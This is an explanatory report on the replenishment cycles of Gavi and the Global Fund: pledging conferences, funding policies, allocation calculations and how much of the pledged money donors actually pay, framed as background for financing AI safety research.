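# Replenishment cycles and pledge fulfilment in Gavi and the Global Fund, and what they imply for financing AI safety research

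## What are Gavi and the Global Fund, and how do they raise money?

Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria are international funds based in Geneva. They collect money, mostly from the governments of rich countries, and spend it on vaccines, medicines and health services in poorer ones. Both raise most of this money through replenishments, which are periodic fundraising rounds where donors pledge money for a fixed number of years. A round usually closes with a conference. A pledge is an announced promise that normally has no legal force, and in many countries a parliament must still approve the money.

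Governments face this difficulty with any public good that needs steady money for longer than one term of office. AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems reliable and under human control, is a recent example. The two health funds have about twenty years' experience with one possible solution.

### Two funds in Geneva

The Gates Foundation, the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN children's agency UNICEF, the World Bank and a group of governments set up Gavi in 2000 because new vaccines were reaching poor countries many years after rich ones, if at all. Health ministries in poor countries could not afford them, and manufacturers saw little market there. Gavi pools the demand of dozens of countries, buys mainly through UNICEF, and uses the size of its orders to bring prices down. At its 2025 summit, two manufacturers announced that the price of one malaria vaccine would fall by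 more than half, to less than US$5. Gavi also pays for emergency stockpiles for outbreaks of diseases such as cholera and Ebola. Recipient countries pay part of the cost, and Gavi (2025) expected them to put a record US$4 billion into their own immunisation programmes over the following five years. Gavi's *Annual progress report 2025* (2026) gives running totals of 1.3 billion children immunised and 23 million lives saved.

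The Global Fund followed in 2002, at the height of the AIDS emergency. According to Ratevosian (2026), in *Ten Questions Shaping the Global Fund's Future*, its founders wanted it to finance programmes that others would run, with independent experts judging the applications. Countries apply for grants to pay for antiretroviral drugs, tuberculosis treatment, mosquito nets, and the clinics and laboratories that support this work. In 2025, programmes in the countries where the Fund invests had 26.9 million people on antiretroviral therapy, treated 7.4 million for tuberculosis and handed out 196 million nets. Those totals include work paid for by other funders and by the countries themselves. The Global Fund's fundraising web page, *Replenishment*, reports that the Fund has spent more than US$69 billion over two decades and that 94% of its income comes from donor governments.

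At its latest funding summit, in June 2025, Gavi secured more than US$9 billion towards a five-year budget of US$11.9 billion. The Global Fund's latest round, which ran from February 2025 to early 2026, secured US$12.64 billion for three years against a target of US$18 billion. That is roughly US$1.8 billion a year for Gavi and US$4.2 billion a year for the Global Fund.

Both boards give votes to members other than governments, unlike the board of a UN agency, where only member states vote. On Gavi's board, WHO, UNICEF, the World Bank and the Gates Foundation hold permanent seats alongside donor governments, recipient governments, vaccine makers, civil society and independent members. The Global Fund divides its voting members into a donor block and a recipient block, now with ten seats each, and a contested decision needs two thirds of the votes in both. The donor block includes private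 companies and foundations, while the recipient block includes non-governmental organisations and people living with the diseases the Fund targets.

Donors that give more have more influence within the Global Fund's donor block. Greene (2005), in *A Technical Note on Financial Management of the Global Fund*, explains that donors had informally set the price of a government seat at about US$100 million a year, and that it had risen to around US$140 million by 2005. Smaller donors pooled their contributions to reach this amount. Traces of this custom remain. After the 2025 round, the Global Fund announced that South Korea now qualified to join a voting constituency, the first such case since 2006.

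Neither fund can make a state pay. Both are foundations under Swiss law, and no treaty obliges a government to contribute. Their income is therefore voluntary, and donors decide how much to give each time. Member states of the UN and WHO, by contrast, owe assessed contributions, which are sums required by the organisation's treaty and set by an agreed scale. In July 2026 Gavi could only welcome an announcement by the United States that it intended to release US$600 million that Congress had already approved for Gavi for fiscal years 2025 and 2026.

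### Why rounds replaced yearly appeals

In its first years the Global Fund relied on ad hoc donations. Donors had contributed US$3.3 billion by the end of 2004, and Greene found that they had paid almost everything they promised, in the year promised or soon after. But most donors pledged for only one year at a time, while the Fund's grants could run for up to five. The Fund also would not sign a grant until it held the money to cover it, so it could not commit income that it could not foresee.

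According to Greene, the Fund estimated in February 2005 that it needed contributions of US$2.2 billion for that year, US$3.6 billion for 2006 and US$3.7 billion for 2007. It held pledges of US$1.3 billion, US$0.7 billion and US$0.4 billion for those years, so donors had promised more than half of what it needed for 2005 but about a tenth of what it needed for 2007.

The World Bank's International Development Association (IDA) lends and gives money to the poorest countries on terms too generous for repayments alone to sustain it, so since the 1960s it has asked donor governments for new multi-year funding every few years. Regional development banks adopted the same practice. Finance and aid ministries therefore knew the procedure well when the Global Fund's board voted in October 2003 to move to periodic replenishment, which the British minister Hilary Benn told parliament would be "on a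 voluntary basis for all public donors" (Hansard, 2003). The board settled the details in March 2004. *Board Decisions Regarding Resource Mobilization* (Rivers, 2004) described the plan as an occasional conference at which donors would pledge for the next two or three years, so that the Fund would know better how much it could spend. Donors could still give more at any time.

The first round took place in 2005, over three meetings in Stockholm, Rome and London. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, chaired it, with Sven Sandström, a former managing director of the World Bank, as vice-chair. The participants wanted a process designed specifically for the Fund. They pledged about US$3.7 billion for 2006 and 2007, roughly half of the estimated need. One weakness of the new system was clear immediately, as several major donors signalled that their budget procedures did not allow a firm pledge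 even for two years (Global Fund, 2005).

Some critics thought the reform did not go far enough. Aidspan, an independent watchdog of the Global Fund, at the time quoted Mohga Kamal Smith of the charity Oxfam, who argued that funding should not depend on voluntary pledges at all and should be "predictable and based on countries' fair shares". This is close to an argument for assessed contributions.

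Sandström's evaluation, summarised in the Global Fund's *Report of the Finance and Audit Committee* (2006), took it as given that contributions were voluntary. It found that the replenishment rounds had established a mechanism for longer-term predictability, brought in extra pledges and given new donors a familiar forum. The process was also lighter than other institutions' replenishments. Sandström thought that some burden-sharing was inevitable, because donors care what others give, and that they need a place to discuss it, which separate yearly appeals to each capital don't provide.

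The forum created tension over who decided policy. Donors about to promise hundreds of millions expect to ask questions, and in 2005 some of their questions were about strategy that the board had not yet settled. The committee insisted that the board, not the replenishment meetings, should decide policy. Sandström considered this tension normal in any replenishment, and manageable.

### From investment case to spending decision

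The Global Fund's Eighth Replenishment, in 2025, shows the steps in order. It began on 18 February with the launch of an investment case, a document that sets out a funding target and the results the money is expected to achieve. The target was US$18 billion. *From pledges to impact* (Welch and Laub, 2025) lists the results that the Fund promised in return: 23 million lives saved, about 400 million infections prevented, and a death rate 64% lower than in 2023. Such a target is the fund's own estimate of need. Donors do not vote on it and need not accept it. In 2005, some donors declined to endorse the part of the estimate that covered future grants because the board had not yet approved any.

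A campaign of several months follows. Fund officials and board members visit donor capitals, advocacy groups lobby their own governments, and sympathetic members of parliament press ministers. In 2025 the Fund's staff worked with legislators in nearly 50 countries. The host government supports the campaign with its diplomats and prestige. Until 2025 a single donor country hosted each pledging conference, and the United Kingdom, Germany, Canada, France and the United States all took a turn. Hosting gives a country a reason to pledge generously, but the United Kingdom co-hosted the 2025 round and pledged £850 million, 15% less than in the previous round.

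Ministers and heads of government then announce their pledges publicly at a pledging conference. The Johannesburg summit of 21 November 2025 raised US$11.34 billion in pledges. Several large donors did not announce a figure there because they had not finished their internal procedures. Japan pledged 81 billion yen four days later, and the European Commission pledged €700 million after that. The Global Fund's *Update on Resource Mobilization and the Eighth Replenishment* (2026), a paper for the February board meeting, reported US$11.9 billion in pledges by 22 January and forecast a final total of US$12.885 billion. The actual total was about US$250 million lower.

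Finally, the board decides how much the Fund can safely promise to countries. Aidspan reported that in February 2026 the board approved US$10.78 billion for the coming period. This is less than the pledge total because it allows for operating costs and restricted gifts, among other adjustments. The Fund uses this figure to work out each country's allocation, which is the amount that country may apply for. Donors pay in instalments over the following years.

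Some money arrives outside this sequence. In October 2026 the board created a Malaria Impact Accelerator to attract additional money restricted to malaria, according to the Global Fund (2026).

Gavi's funding rounds work in much the same way but cover five years instead of three. Gavi co-hosted its June 2025 summit in Brussels with the European Union and the Gates Foundation. Some established donors could not name a sum there either, because the date did not fit their domestic budget cycles.

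### Co-hosts and the rolling round

The 2025 Global Fund round differed from earlier rounds in two ways. South Africa and the United Kingdom hosted it together, so a recipient country helped lead the round and the conference took place in Africa for the first time. The Fund also ran what it calls a rolling replenishment, in which donors could pledge at events in Seville in July, New York in September and Berlin in October, before the summit in Johannesburg.

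The Fund adopted the rolling format because governments set their budgets on different dates, so a single conference comes at the wrong time for some of them. The same mismatch had troubled the first round twenty years earlier. In a year of elections and aid cuts, the Fund preferred to take each pledge as soon as a government could make it. But donors who can pledge at any time can also wait, and the February paper reported that it had been hard to maintain urgency and to stop early pledges from easing the pressure on other donors.

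The July edition of the Global Fund's *Update on Resource Mobilization and the Eighth Replenishment* (2026) takes a firmer view, concluding that a rolling round can work, but "only when anchored by a clear endpoint", because otherwise donors put off their decisions. The Fund's staff expect co-hosting to become the standard model, since having two hosts makes a round less dependent on one country's political calendar. These conclusions come from the people who ran the campaign and rest on one round. Aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, so nobody can say how much a conventional round would have raised. The advice about an end date is more credible because the Fund is admitting a fault in its own design.

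### The calendars

The Global Fund's dates confuse newcomers because each round has two three-year periods. Donors pledge for an allocation period, and countries spend the resulting grants over a grant cycle that starts about a year later, since they must first write applications, pass an independent review and sign agreements. Gavi uses a single five-year period for both pledges and spending. The current one is Gavi 6.0.

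| Round | Pledging conference | Years that the pledges cover | When countries spend the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund, Seventh Replenishment | New York, September 2022 | 2023–2025 | Grant Cycle 7, mostly 2024–2026 |
| Global Fund, Eighth Replenishment | Johannesburg, November 2025 | 2026–2028 | Grant Cycle 8, 2027–2029 |
| Gavi 6.0 | Brussels, June 2025 | 2026–2030 | 2026–2030 |

The Global Fund raises money every three years and Gavi every five, so they usually appeal to donors in different years. In 2025, both held fundraising conferences, five months apart, and asked many of the same governments for money. The Global Fund's audit and finance committee has since listed overlapping replenishments and donor fatigue among the risks to its fundraising.

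Because spending lags behind pledging, the Global Fund also always manages two rounds at once. During 2026 it was still collecting late payments on the 2022 pledges and had begun to collect on the 2025 ones, while countries spent their Grant Cycle 7 money and applied for Grant Cycle 8.

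## How does a pledge become money the funds can spend?

A pledge becomes spendable money through two parallel processes. The donor government has to find the money in its budget, sign an agreement and pay. The fund's board divides up the income it expects, countries apply for their shares, and the fund's staff release the money year by year. The fund starts its process long before donors finish paying. The Global Fund's board settled the amounts for 2026–2028 in February 2026, and by the end of March donors had paid less than a tenth of their pledges.

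### Who can stop the money

For the fund's own stages, the table follows the Global Fund's procedure.

| Stage | What exists at this point | Who can stop or delay the money |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | A sum named in public | The government that named it, or the next one |
| Appropriation | A legislature's approval to spend | The legislature, which may vote less or nothing |
| Contribution agreement | A signed amount, timetable and conditions | The donor's ministry, by not signing |
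| Payment | Cash or a promissory note | The donor's executive, even after the legislature has approved the money |
| Allocation | A sum that a country may apply for | The fund's board |
| Grant | A signed agreement, typically for three years | Expert reviewers, the board, or a country that applies too late |
| Disbursement | Cash in the programme's account | The fund's staff |

Donors do not always follow this order, and many legislatures approve only one year's money at a time. Some donors pay with a promissory note, a signed promise to pay a fixed sum on demand or on a set date. The donor keeps its cash a little longer, and the fund gets a claim it can include in its plans. Money can still be delayed after a legislature approves it. In July 2026, Gavi was still waiting for American money that Congress had already approved.

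A country can draw on its allocation only once, and must do so before a deadline. Under the Global Fund's *Design Funding Request and Sign Quality Grants*, a panel of independent experts or a committee of senior staff reviews the proposed grant before the board approves it. The money is then paid in instalments. The Global Fund's *Operational Policy Manual* requires grant recipients to report their results against targets and their spending against the budget, and to request a disbursement once a year. Staff assess the programme's performance before deciding how much to release.

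### Unpaid pledges and undisbursed cash

Pledged money may fail to reach a country because the donor has not paid the fund, or because the fund has the cash but has not yet passed it on. People often confuse these two causes.

By the end of March 2026, donors had pledged US$12.65 billion to the Global Fund's Eighth Replenishment, signed agreements for US$2.8 billion and paid US$921 million, according to the Fund's July report to its board. More than US$11 billion was therefore still unpaid, and donors had not yet signed agreements for most of it. Little of this was late, because the pledges cover 2026 to 2028.

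The US$921 million is part of the other gap. Grant Cycle 8 does not begin until 2027, so the earliest payments reach the Fund many months before the programmes need them. The Fund must also permanently hold three months' worth of spending in reserve, which is roughly US$1 billion at the Eighth Replenishment's rate of spending.

A fund can therefore hold a large bank balance while its donors owe it billions. The two problems need separate remedies: faster grant-making to reduce the balance, and pressure on donors to collect what they owe.

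In the Seventh Replenishment, most of the unpaid money was in pledges that donors had never put into an agreement, which suggests that pledges tend to stall before signing. By March 2026, donors had signed agreements worth US$12.24 billion and paid US$11.9 billion. The signed total is therefore a much better guide to a fund's income than the announced total, though this doesn't show that signing makes a government pay, since a cautious ministry may sign only once it has the money.

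### The Comprehensive Funding Policy

The Global Fund no longer needs the full sum in hand before it signs a grant. Its current rules, the *Amended and Restated Comprehensive Funding Policy* (2016), apply different tests to what it promises and what it pays.

The test for promises is that, over the whole three-year allocation period, expected spending must not exceed expected income. Announced pledges count as income after some deductions, whether or not the donor has signed anything. The Fund uses this test when it tells countries how much they may apply for, and again when it signs grants.

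The test for payments covers the next twelve months and is much stricter. The Fund may take on a liability only if cash, or something close to cash, will cover it within the year. The unconditional part of a contribution agreement or promissory note qualifies if authorised people have signed the document, it names a fixed amount in a freely convertible currency, and the money falls due within those twelve months.

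The annual funding decision links the two tests. In it, staff commit the Fund to a grant's payments for the period ahead, usually a year. A country may have a signed three-year grant, but the Fund takes on the liability for it one year at a time. This lets the Fund plan around donors' pledges without spending money it doesn't have. The country carries more of the risk, since the later years of its grant depend on pledges that donors may not yet have signed.

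If payments exceed income, the Fund draws first on its reserve. It may then use a short-term credit line that its audit and finance committee has approved in advance. It cannot count the borrowed cash as new income or use it to rebuild the reserve.

If the three-year forecast falls short by less than 5%, the policy also says that staff must manage the gap while trying to protect the allocations already announced to countries. If the gap is 5% or more, staff may ask the board to authorise further measures. If the Fund cannot agree on measures or carry them out in time, funding for every use falls by the same proportion.

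### From US$12.643 billion to US$10.783 billion

The promise test produced the figures that the board approved in February 2026. The Global Fund's *2026–2028 Allocation Period* (2026) sets out the calculation.

| Line | US$ billion | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Announced pledges | 12.643 | 12.643 |
| Adjustments for set-asides, risk, exchange rates and similar items | −0.588 | 12.055 |
| Unspent money from 2023–2025 | +0.200 | 12.255 |
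| Operating costs for 2027–2029 | −0.930 | 11.325 |
| Restricted money | −0.544 | 10.780 |
| Catalytic investments | −0.260 | 10.520 |
| Overallocation | +0.263 | 10.783 |

The running total drops by a thousandth at the fifth line because of rounding.

The dollar value of announced pledges is an estimate, because most donors pledge in their own currency. Muniu (2025), in *Global Fund fine-tunes financial calculations for Eighth Replenishment amid currency volatility*, explains that the Fund converts each pledge at the exchange rate on the day of the announcement and can correct the figure if rates move a lot. The list of pledges that the Global Fund (2025) published at the Johannesburg summit values Germany's €1 billion at US$1,154.1 million. A one-cent change in the euro's value against the dollar changes the value of that pledge by US$10 million.

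**Adjustments.** Most of this deduction is for set-asides, the parts of a pledge that the donor keeps back for technical assistance, such as experts who help countries run their grants. The donor counts this money in its pledge, but the Fund cannot allocate it. The adjusted pledge total, after the deduction, is US$12.055 billion.

The Fund calls the ratio of adjusted pledges to announced pledges "pledge quality". It is 95% for this round, which the Fund compares with 86% for the Seventh Replenishment in the main text of its paper. Its staff told the finance committee that this comparison was unsound, because the 86% dated from September 2025, late in that cycle. The estimate at the equivalent early stage of the Seventh Replenishment was 85%. The improvement is large either way, because ten percentage points on a round of this size are worth almost US$1.3 billion.

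High pledge quality does not mean that donors will pay. In December 2025 the finance committee was considering adjustments of US$632 million, of which staff attributed about US$550 million to set-asides. That left about US$80 million, well under 1% of the pledges, for non-payment, exchange rates and everything else. The Fund was relying on other tools to deal with donors that do not pay what they pledged.

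The Fund expects to have US$0.200 billion left unspent from the 2023–2025 allocation period, less than the US$0.250 billion it carried into that period. Staff described the US$0.200 billion as the most they could prudently carry forward.

**Operating costs** cover the Fund's own staff and administration. The forecast is US$930 million, though the board still approves a budget every year. That is 9.3% lower than in the previous cycle, and the real cut is deeper because the Swiss franc has risen from about US$1.03 to US$1.24. Staff estimate that the US$930 million is really worth about US$834 million.

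Donors have restricted some of the money to particular purposes, so it counts towards the headline total but not towards the general pot. About US$428 million of this restricted money comes from private donors. Another US$117 million comes through Debt2Health, in which a creditor government cancels a poor country's debt and the country spends money on health instead. Work paid for with restricted money can begin only once the donor's cash has arrived, which is a stricter rule than the one for unrestricted money.

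The board keeps US$0.260 billion for **catalytic investments**, which fund shared priorities outside the formula that divides money among countries. Some of the restricted private money also goes to these priorities. This was the contested part of the package. The board approved it, although the United States did not support the decision, according to well-placed sources cited in *Global Fund Board's 54th Meeting* (Djoko Kamgain, 2026).

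**Overallocation.** The last line raises the total, so the Fund promises countries slightly more than it expects to have. It does this because countries as a group never spend everything they receive. A programme may start late, or pay less for its drugs than planned. If the Fund allocated only what it expected to have, some of the money would go unused until the next cycle.

Staff expected countries to have between 2.5% and 3.5% of the money left at the end of Grant Cycle 7, compared with 5% to 8% in earlier cycles. They chose to add 2.5%, the bottom of the Cycle 7 range, which is US$0.263 billion on a base of US$10.520 billion. The previous cycle's figure was 5%. If countries spent every dollar, the gap would be about 2.5%, which is small enough for staff to manage without going to the board.

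The Global Fund reports that country allocations have fallen 9.3% since the previous cycle. It measures the fall from US$11.895 billion, the amount left after it cut that cycle's grants partway through. Three years earlier, the board had approved US$12.903 billion, according to the Global Fund's *2023–2025 Allocation Period* (2022). At the same stage of the current cycle, the board approved US$10.780 billion, about 16% less.

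Restrictions on pledged money can reduce country allocations, as smaller pledges do. In December 2025 staff expected total pledges of US$12.892 billion and country allocations of US$11.111 billion. By February the pledge total had fallen by US$0.249 billion, and country allocations had fallen by US$0.328 billion. Allocations fell by more than pledges mainly because restricted money had grown from about US$0.43 billion to US$0.544 billion.

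### Counting pledges that donors have not made

Some donors were still undecided in December 2025, and the Fund chose to count some of their money in advance. It used a new tool called the Pledge Confidence Framework, which sorts pledges into three classes. If the Fund had left these donors out and raised the allocations later, countries would have planned for cuts that might never come.

A C1 pledge is one the donor has announced publicly and documented in full, for example with a signed pledge sheet or a national budget entry. The Fund records it under the donor's name and makes the standard deductions.

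C2 covers donors that have indicated a pledge is coming, whether as an exact sum or a range, but have not formalised it. If the sum and conditions are clear, the Fund may record the pledge under the donor's name. Otherwise it goes into the "Other Public Donors" line. The pledges from Japan and the European Commission were among those that later moved out of that line.

In class C3 there is no pledge and no letter, only the staff's judgement, based on negotiations, that money will probably come. To count it, they must

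- be 90% confident that the pledge will materialise, and record their reasons;
- expect at least 90% of it to come without earmarking;
- expect it to become a C1 pledge within 90 days, or else adjust it for risk in a later forecast.

The pledge must also be worth at least US$10 million.

Because a C3 pledge may never materialise, every allocation letter for 2026–2028 contains a deallocation clause, which lets the Fund take back part of what it has offered. Donors are meant to formalise such pledges before the expert panel reviews a country's application, or at the latest before the Fund and the country negotiate the grant. If a donor does not, staff first revise the payment forecast with the teams that manage each country's grants, and can then withhold disbursements. Formal deallocation is the last resort, and the Fund has given itself until the first quarter of 2027 to complete it.

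The Fund had already taken back money during the previous cycle, and it presents the clause as a lesson from that experience. The clause protects the Fund's accounts by passing the risk of a shortfall to countries. A health ministry may write its application around a sum that depends partly on a donor that has made no pledge, and it may learn that the sum has been cut just as the new grants begin.

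It is unclear how far to trust the 90% figure. The staff who estimate the odds work for the organisation that is raising the money, and they write that the framework also helps them "manage replenishment optics". A single round is also too little evidence to show whether pledges rated at 90% arrive nine times out of ten. Their December forecast of total pledges was only 2% too high, which is a good result in a year when several large donors were undecided, but it doesn't show whether donors pay what they announce.

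### Gavi's qualifying resources

Gavi also plans to spend more than its donors have signed for, but it separates firm from hoped-for money differently. It uses the term "qualifying resources" for the money it may count when it makes commitments. Under its programme funding policy, these include cash and investments on hand, except for money in an escrow account that UNICEF controls for buying vaccines. They also include future contributions under signed agreements "or otherwise confirmed in writing". An earlier version of the list, in Gavi's *Terminology and rounding* (2020), called them "assured resources" and already included projected investment income.

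Ravelo (2024) reported in *Gavi launches $9B replenishment target* that Gavi's US$11.9 billion target combined US$9 billion in new pledges with US$2.9 billion already available. After the Brussels summit, the board cut planned spending to US$10 billion, and later additions brought it to about US$10.2 billion. Gavi's *Financial Forecast Additional Information* (2026), prepared for the July board meeting, shows how much of that sum was firm.

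| Source of money for 2026–2030 | US$ million |
|---|---|
| Direct contributions from donors | 5,293 |
| International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm) | 1,341 |
| Interest and investment income | 684 |
| Repurposed money | 1,702 |
| Cash and investment reserve | 242 |
| **Qualifying resources** | **9,261** |
| Pledges awaiting final confirmation | 323 |
| Further opportunities | 655 |
| **Total forecast resources** | **10,239** |

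IFFIm raises money for Gavi by selling bonds and repaying them with long-term donor pledges. Gavi's *Resource Mobilisation Update* (2026) divides IFFIm's contribution into US$566 million from new commitments and US$776 million from earlier pledges and a released financial buffer. Together with the direct contributions, the new commitments make up about US$5.9 billion of new donor money, or 63% of qualifying resources.

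The rest is older money or investment income. The largest part, US$1.7 billion, is repurposed money, mostly left over from funds that donors gave Gavi to buy COVID-19 vaccines. The donors have agreed that Gavi may spend these leftover funds on its ordinary programmes. The US$242 million in the reserve line is carried over from the previous five-year period. Repurposed and carried-over money together make up about a fifth of qualifying resources. Adding the earlier IFFIm money raises the share to nearly 30%.

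All of this buys vaccines as well as new money would. But a government that releases an unused pandemic balance asks nothing more of its taxpayers, and it can release that balance only once. Gavi asked for US$9 billion of new money in 2024, but the US$9 billion it counted in 2026 includes old money. Donor Tracker's *Beyond the headline* (2026) urges campaigners to follow actual flows for this reason, and the detailed view of Donor Tracker's donor funding database shows only new money.

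A pledge can also qualify before the donor signs an agreement. By July 2026 Gavi had concluded 29 agreements worth US$2.7 billion, about 35% by value of the donor agreements and pandemic-money amendments it needed. For the rest, written confirmation was enough to qualify. The Global Fund would include money confirmed only in writing in its three-year plan but could not use it to cover the coming year's payments. As a second safeguard, Gavi's staff may commit money only in line with both qualifying resources and the cash-flow forecast.

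Gavi's count of qualifying resources rose by US$806 million between December 2025 and July 2026, but its forecast total rose by only US$189 million. The other US$617 million matched an equal fall in the two lines for unconfirmed money, so that part of the increase came from Gavi becoming surer of income it already expected.

The extra US$189 million came from a separate fund that encourages vaccine manufacturing in Africa. Europa Press's *Gavi mantiene su objetivo de vacunar a 500 millones de niños más* (2026) reported after the July meeting that the board had approved €165 million for African vaccines, about the same sum. Most of the money will pay for doses made in Africa, and Gavi can spend that part only as manufacturers obtain WHO's approval and start selling.

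Gavi's audit and finance committee reviewed the forecast in May and June before recommending it to the board, according to Gavi's *AFC Chair report* (2026). Under the plan it endorsed, Gavi would spend US$10.155 billion, about US$0.9 billion more than its qualifying resources. Gavi's *Financial update, including forecast* (2026) lists that gap as a risk. Of the unconfirmed money, the US$323 million comes from donors that Gavi can identify but does not name. The US$655 million is less certain and combines possible new pledges, more repurposing and future inflows from the pandemic programme.

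Late payment is a separate risk. Gavi estimates that up to US$500 million could arrive later than planned, mostly in the first years of the period while donors finish their agreements, and it would borrow to cover the delay. Small delays are routine. Gavi's *Financial update, including forecast and budget* (2025) recorded a drop of US$65 million in direct contributions for 2021–2025, with some payments moving from 2025 into 2026.

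These are the latest figures that Gavi's board has considered. The board next meets on 9 and 10 December 2026, according to Gavi's *Board papers* (2026), when staff are due to present a new forecast. By then the United States' US$600 million may have moved closer to payment. Gavi has also announced up to US$214 million from GiveWell, which directs donations to charities it considers highly cost-effective, for malaria vaccines.

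## How much of the pledged money arrives, and how steady is it between cycles?

Donors eventually pay most of what they pledge to the Global Fund, but the share received within three months of a cycle's close fell from 95% of adjusted pledges to 92% and then 86% over the last three completed cycles. A drop in pledges from one round to the next can cost the Fund more than unpaid pledges do. Donors pledged 19% less in the Eighth Replenishment than in the Seventh, or about 27% less after inflation.

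### Cash at the same stage of each cycle

The Global Fund tracks payment with a conversion rate, the cash received as a share of adjusted pledges. Donors pay over three years or longer, so two rounds are comparable only at the same point in their cycles. The Fund made this comparison in its July 2026 board paper, using figures for 31 March.

| Replenishment | Years that the pledges cover | Paid three months into the cycle | Paid three months after the cycle ended |
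|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 2017–2019 | – | 95% |
| Sixth | 2020–2022 | 5% | 92% |
| Seventh | 2023–2025 | 7% | 86% |
| Eighth | 2026–2028 | 8% | due in 2029 |

The Seventh Replenishment was nine percentage points behind the Fifth in the share of pledges paid. Each point is worth about US$138 million, so the difference is more than US$1.2 billion. The Fund's staff call the unpaid pledges a concern and are asking donors to explain them.

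They are more optimistic about the Eighth, describing its 8% conversion rate as an encouraging early sign. The Seventh's record gives little support for that, since it was also ahead of the Sixth at this stage, by 7% to 5%, but was six points behind three years later. A single payment can move the early figure. One percentage point of the Eighth's conversion rate is about US$120 million, and according to the Global Fund's *Annual Financial Report 2025*, one government had paid its entire pledge before the cycle began.

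Pandemic money makes the Sixth Replenishment's payment record look better than it was. In 2020 and 2021 donors gave the Global Fund an extra US$4.6 billion to respond to COVID-19, and they paid it quickly. The Global Fund's *Financial Performance as at 30th September 2025* (2026) compares the Sixth and Seventh Replenishments three months before each cycle ended. The Sixth had received 84% of its adjusted pledges and the Seventh 83%. In the Sixth, however, donors had paid 98% of the COVID-19 money but only 79% of the money for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, so the Seventh was four points ahead on the Fund's ordinary work.

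The Seventh fell behind the Sixth in the following six months. Its conversion rate rose by only three points, from 83% to 86%, while the Sixth's rate for the three diseases rose by at least ten points over the same stretch. That minimum assumes that the Sixth's 92% includes the COVID-19 money and that donors had by then paid all of it. If so, the Sixth's rate for the three diseases was about 89%, and the Seventh trailed it by about three points instead of six.

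### 86% of what?

The Fund had received US$11.9 billion for the Seventh Replenishment by March 2026, and the percentage this represents varies widely depending on the total it is divided by.

| Total used for comparison | US$ billion | Share received |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 18.00 | 66% |
| Announced pledges, latest total | 15.85 | 75% |
| Announced pledges, 2023 total | 15.67 | 76% |
| Adjusted pledges | about 13.8 | 86% |
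| Signed contribution agreements | 12.24 | 97% |

Announced pledges are the better measure for judging whether governments kept their public promises. Adjusted pledges are more useful to the Fund's treasurers, who need to know how much of the money they were counting on has come in. The 86% paid is a share of adjusted pledges, so applying it to the announced total of US$15.67 billion overestimates the cash received by about US$1.6 billion.

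There is also a trap in the Fund's own vocabulary. The Seventh's pledge quality happens to be 86% as well. The two ratios measure different losses, and multiplying them gives the share of announced pledges that has arrived as cash:

cash ÷ announced = (adjusted ÷ announced) × (cash ÷ adjusted)

For the Seventh this is 0.86 × 0.86, or about 74%, which differs from the table's 75% because of rounding. The Eighth starts with a pledge quality of 95%, so the Fund would receive about 82% of the headline total even if the conversion rate were no better than the Seventh's.

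Announced pledges for the Global Fund's Seventh Replenishment exceed the cash received by about US$3.95 billion. Roughly half of the gap is money donors have not paid, and the rest is adjustments. The Global Fund's *Update on Resource Mobilization* (2023) put set-asides for technical assistance at about US$700 million. Most of the remaining adjustments were American money that other donors had not matched. Ravelo (2022) explains in *Global Fund replenishment* that US law limits the American contribution to a third of the Fund's total funding, so the US pledge of US$6 billion required US$12 billion from everyone else. Other donors pledged about US$9.7 billion. Applied to that round alone, the limit would release US$4.8 billion and leave nearly US$1.2 billion that the US had announced but could not pay.

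The conversion rate can rise without any new money coming in. Its denominator is adjusted pledges, which include deductions for risk, so the rate goes up when the Fund decides a doubtful pledge will never be paid and removes it. A rising rate is therefore reliable evidence of new payments only if the adjusted total has stayed the same. In September 2025 the Fund classed US$1.7 billion of Seventh Replenishment pledges as uncertain but kept them in the adjusted total. Had it removed them, the March 2026 rate would have been about 98%.

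### Late money and lost money

A low conversion rate does not show whether the missing money is late or will never arrive. In May 2025, the Global Fund's board received two descriptions of the same accounts. The Fund's *Update on Resource Mobilization and the Eighth Replenishment Campaign* (2025) reported that US$8 billion, or 59% of the Seventh Replenishment, had arrived as cash, and called conversion "on track". Just before the board met, staff told its members that an estimated 42%, or US$6.13 billion, was still pending, according to the Developed Country NGO Delegation, which represents charities from richer countries and holds one of the board's twenty votes. Staff proposed to slow and cut grants so that the Fund would not run out of money.

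Much of the pending money arrived later. Cash received from the Seventh Replenishment reached US$11.43 billion by the end of September 2025 and US$11.89 billion by the end of December. Donors paid about US$3.9 billion between the May figures and the end of December, nearly two thirds of what had been pending.

Payments then almost stopped between December and March, when the total rose only from US$11.89 billion to US$11.9 billion, leaving about US$1.9 billion unpaid. A few slow months are weak evidence that donors will default. The Sixth Replenishment was at 92% in March 2023 and had gained only one point by June, but a year later it had reached 99%.

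The Seventh Replenishment, however, would need another US$1.8 billion to reach 99%, but donors have signed agreements for only about US$0.34 billion of the unpaid money. If those donors pay in full and no others pay anything, it will reach only about 88%.

Welch and Laub calculate that donors have not converted 8.5% of all pledges over the Fund's history into contributions. That figure includes set-asides, which donors spend on the same diseases, so the default rate is lower. The Fund does not publish the split, so nobody outside it can say how much lower. Some of the 8.5% may also still arrive.

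For a recipient country, a late payment can have the same effect as one that never arrives. By September 2025 the Fund had reduced its planned spending to allow for the uncertain US$1.7 billion. If a donor pays in 2027, the money can go into a later cycle, but it cannot pay for a clinic's work in 2025. The pledge still eventually counts as fulfilled in the conversion rate, so a long-run average such as Welch and Laub's understates the harm done by delay.

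### Gavi counts different things

Gavi's board papers focus on qualifying resources, meaning income firm enough to commit. The Global Fund reports how much cash donors have paid against their pledges, so the two sets of figures cannot be compared directly.

Gavi's *Audit & Finance Committee Chair Report* (2026) gives total resources of US$31.5 billion and spending of US$27.5 billion for 2021–2025, the broadest figures for Gavi's last period. The ratio of spending to resources is not a pledge fulfilment rate, because the resources include recipient countries' own payments for vaccines, money for COVID-19 vaccines and the proceeds of financial instruments, and the spending includes money from all sources.

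Limited evidence suggests that Gavi's donors have a good record of paying their pledges. Late in 2025, Gavi lowered its forecast of direct contributions by US$65 million, less than 1% of the US$8.8 billion that donors had pledged in 2020. But this was a single late revision, and it does not capture any pledges that Gavi had removed from its forecasts earlier.

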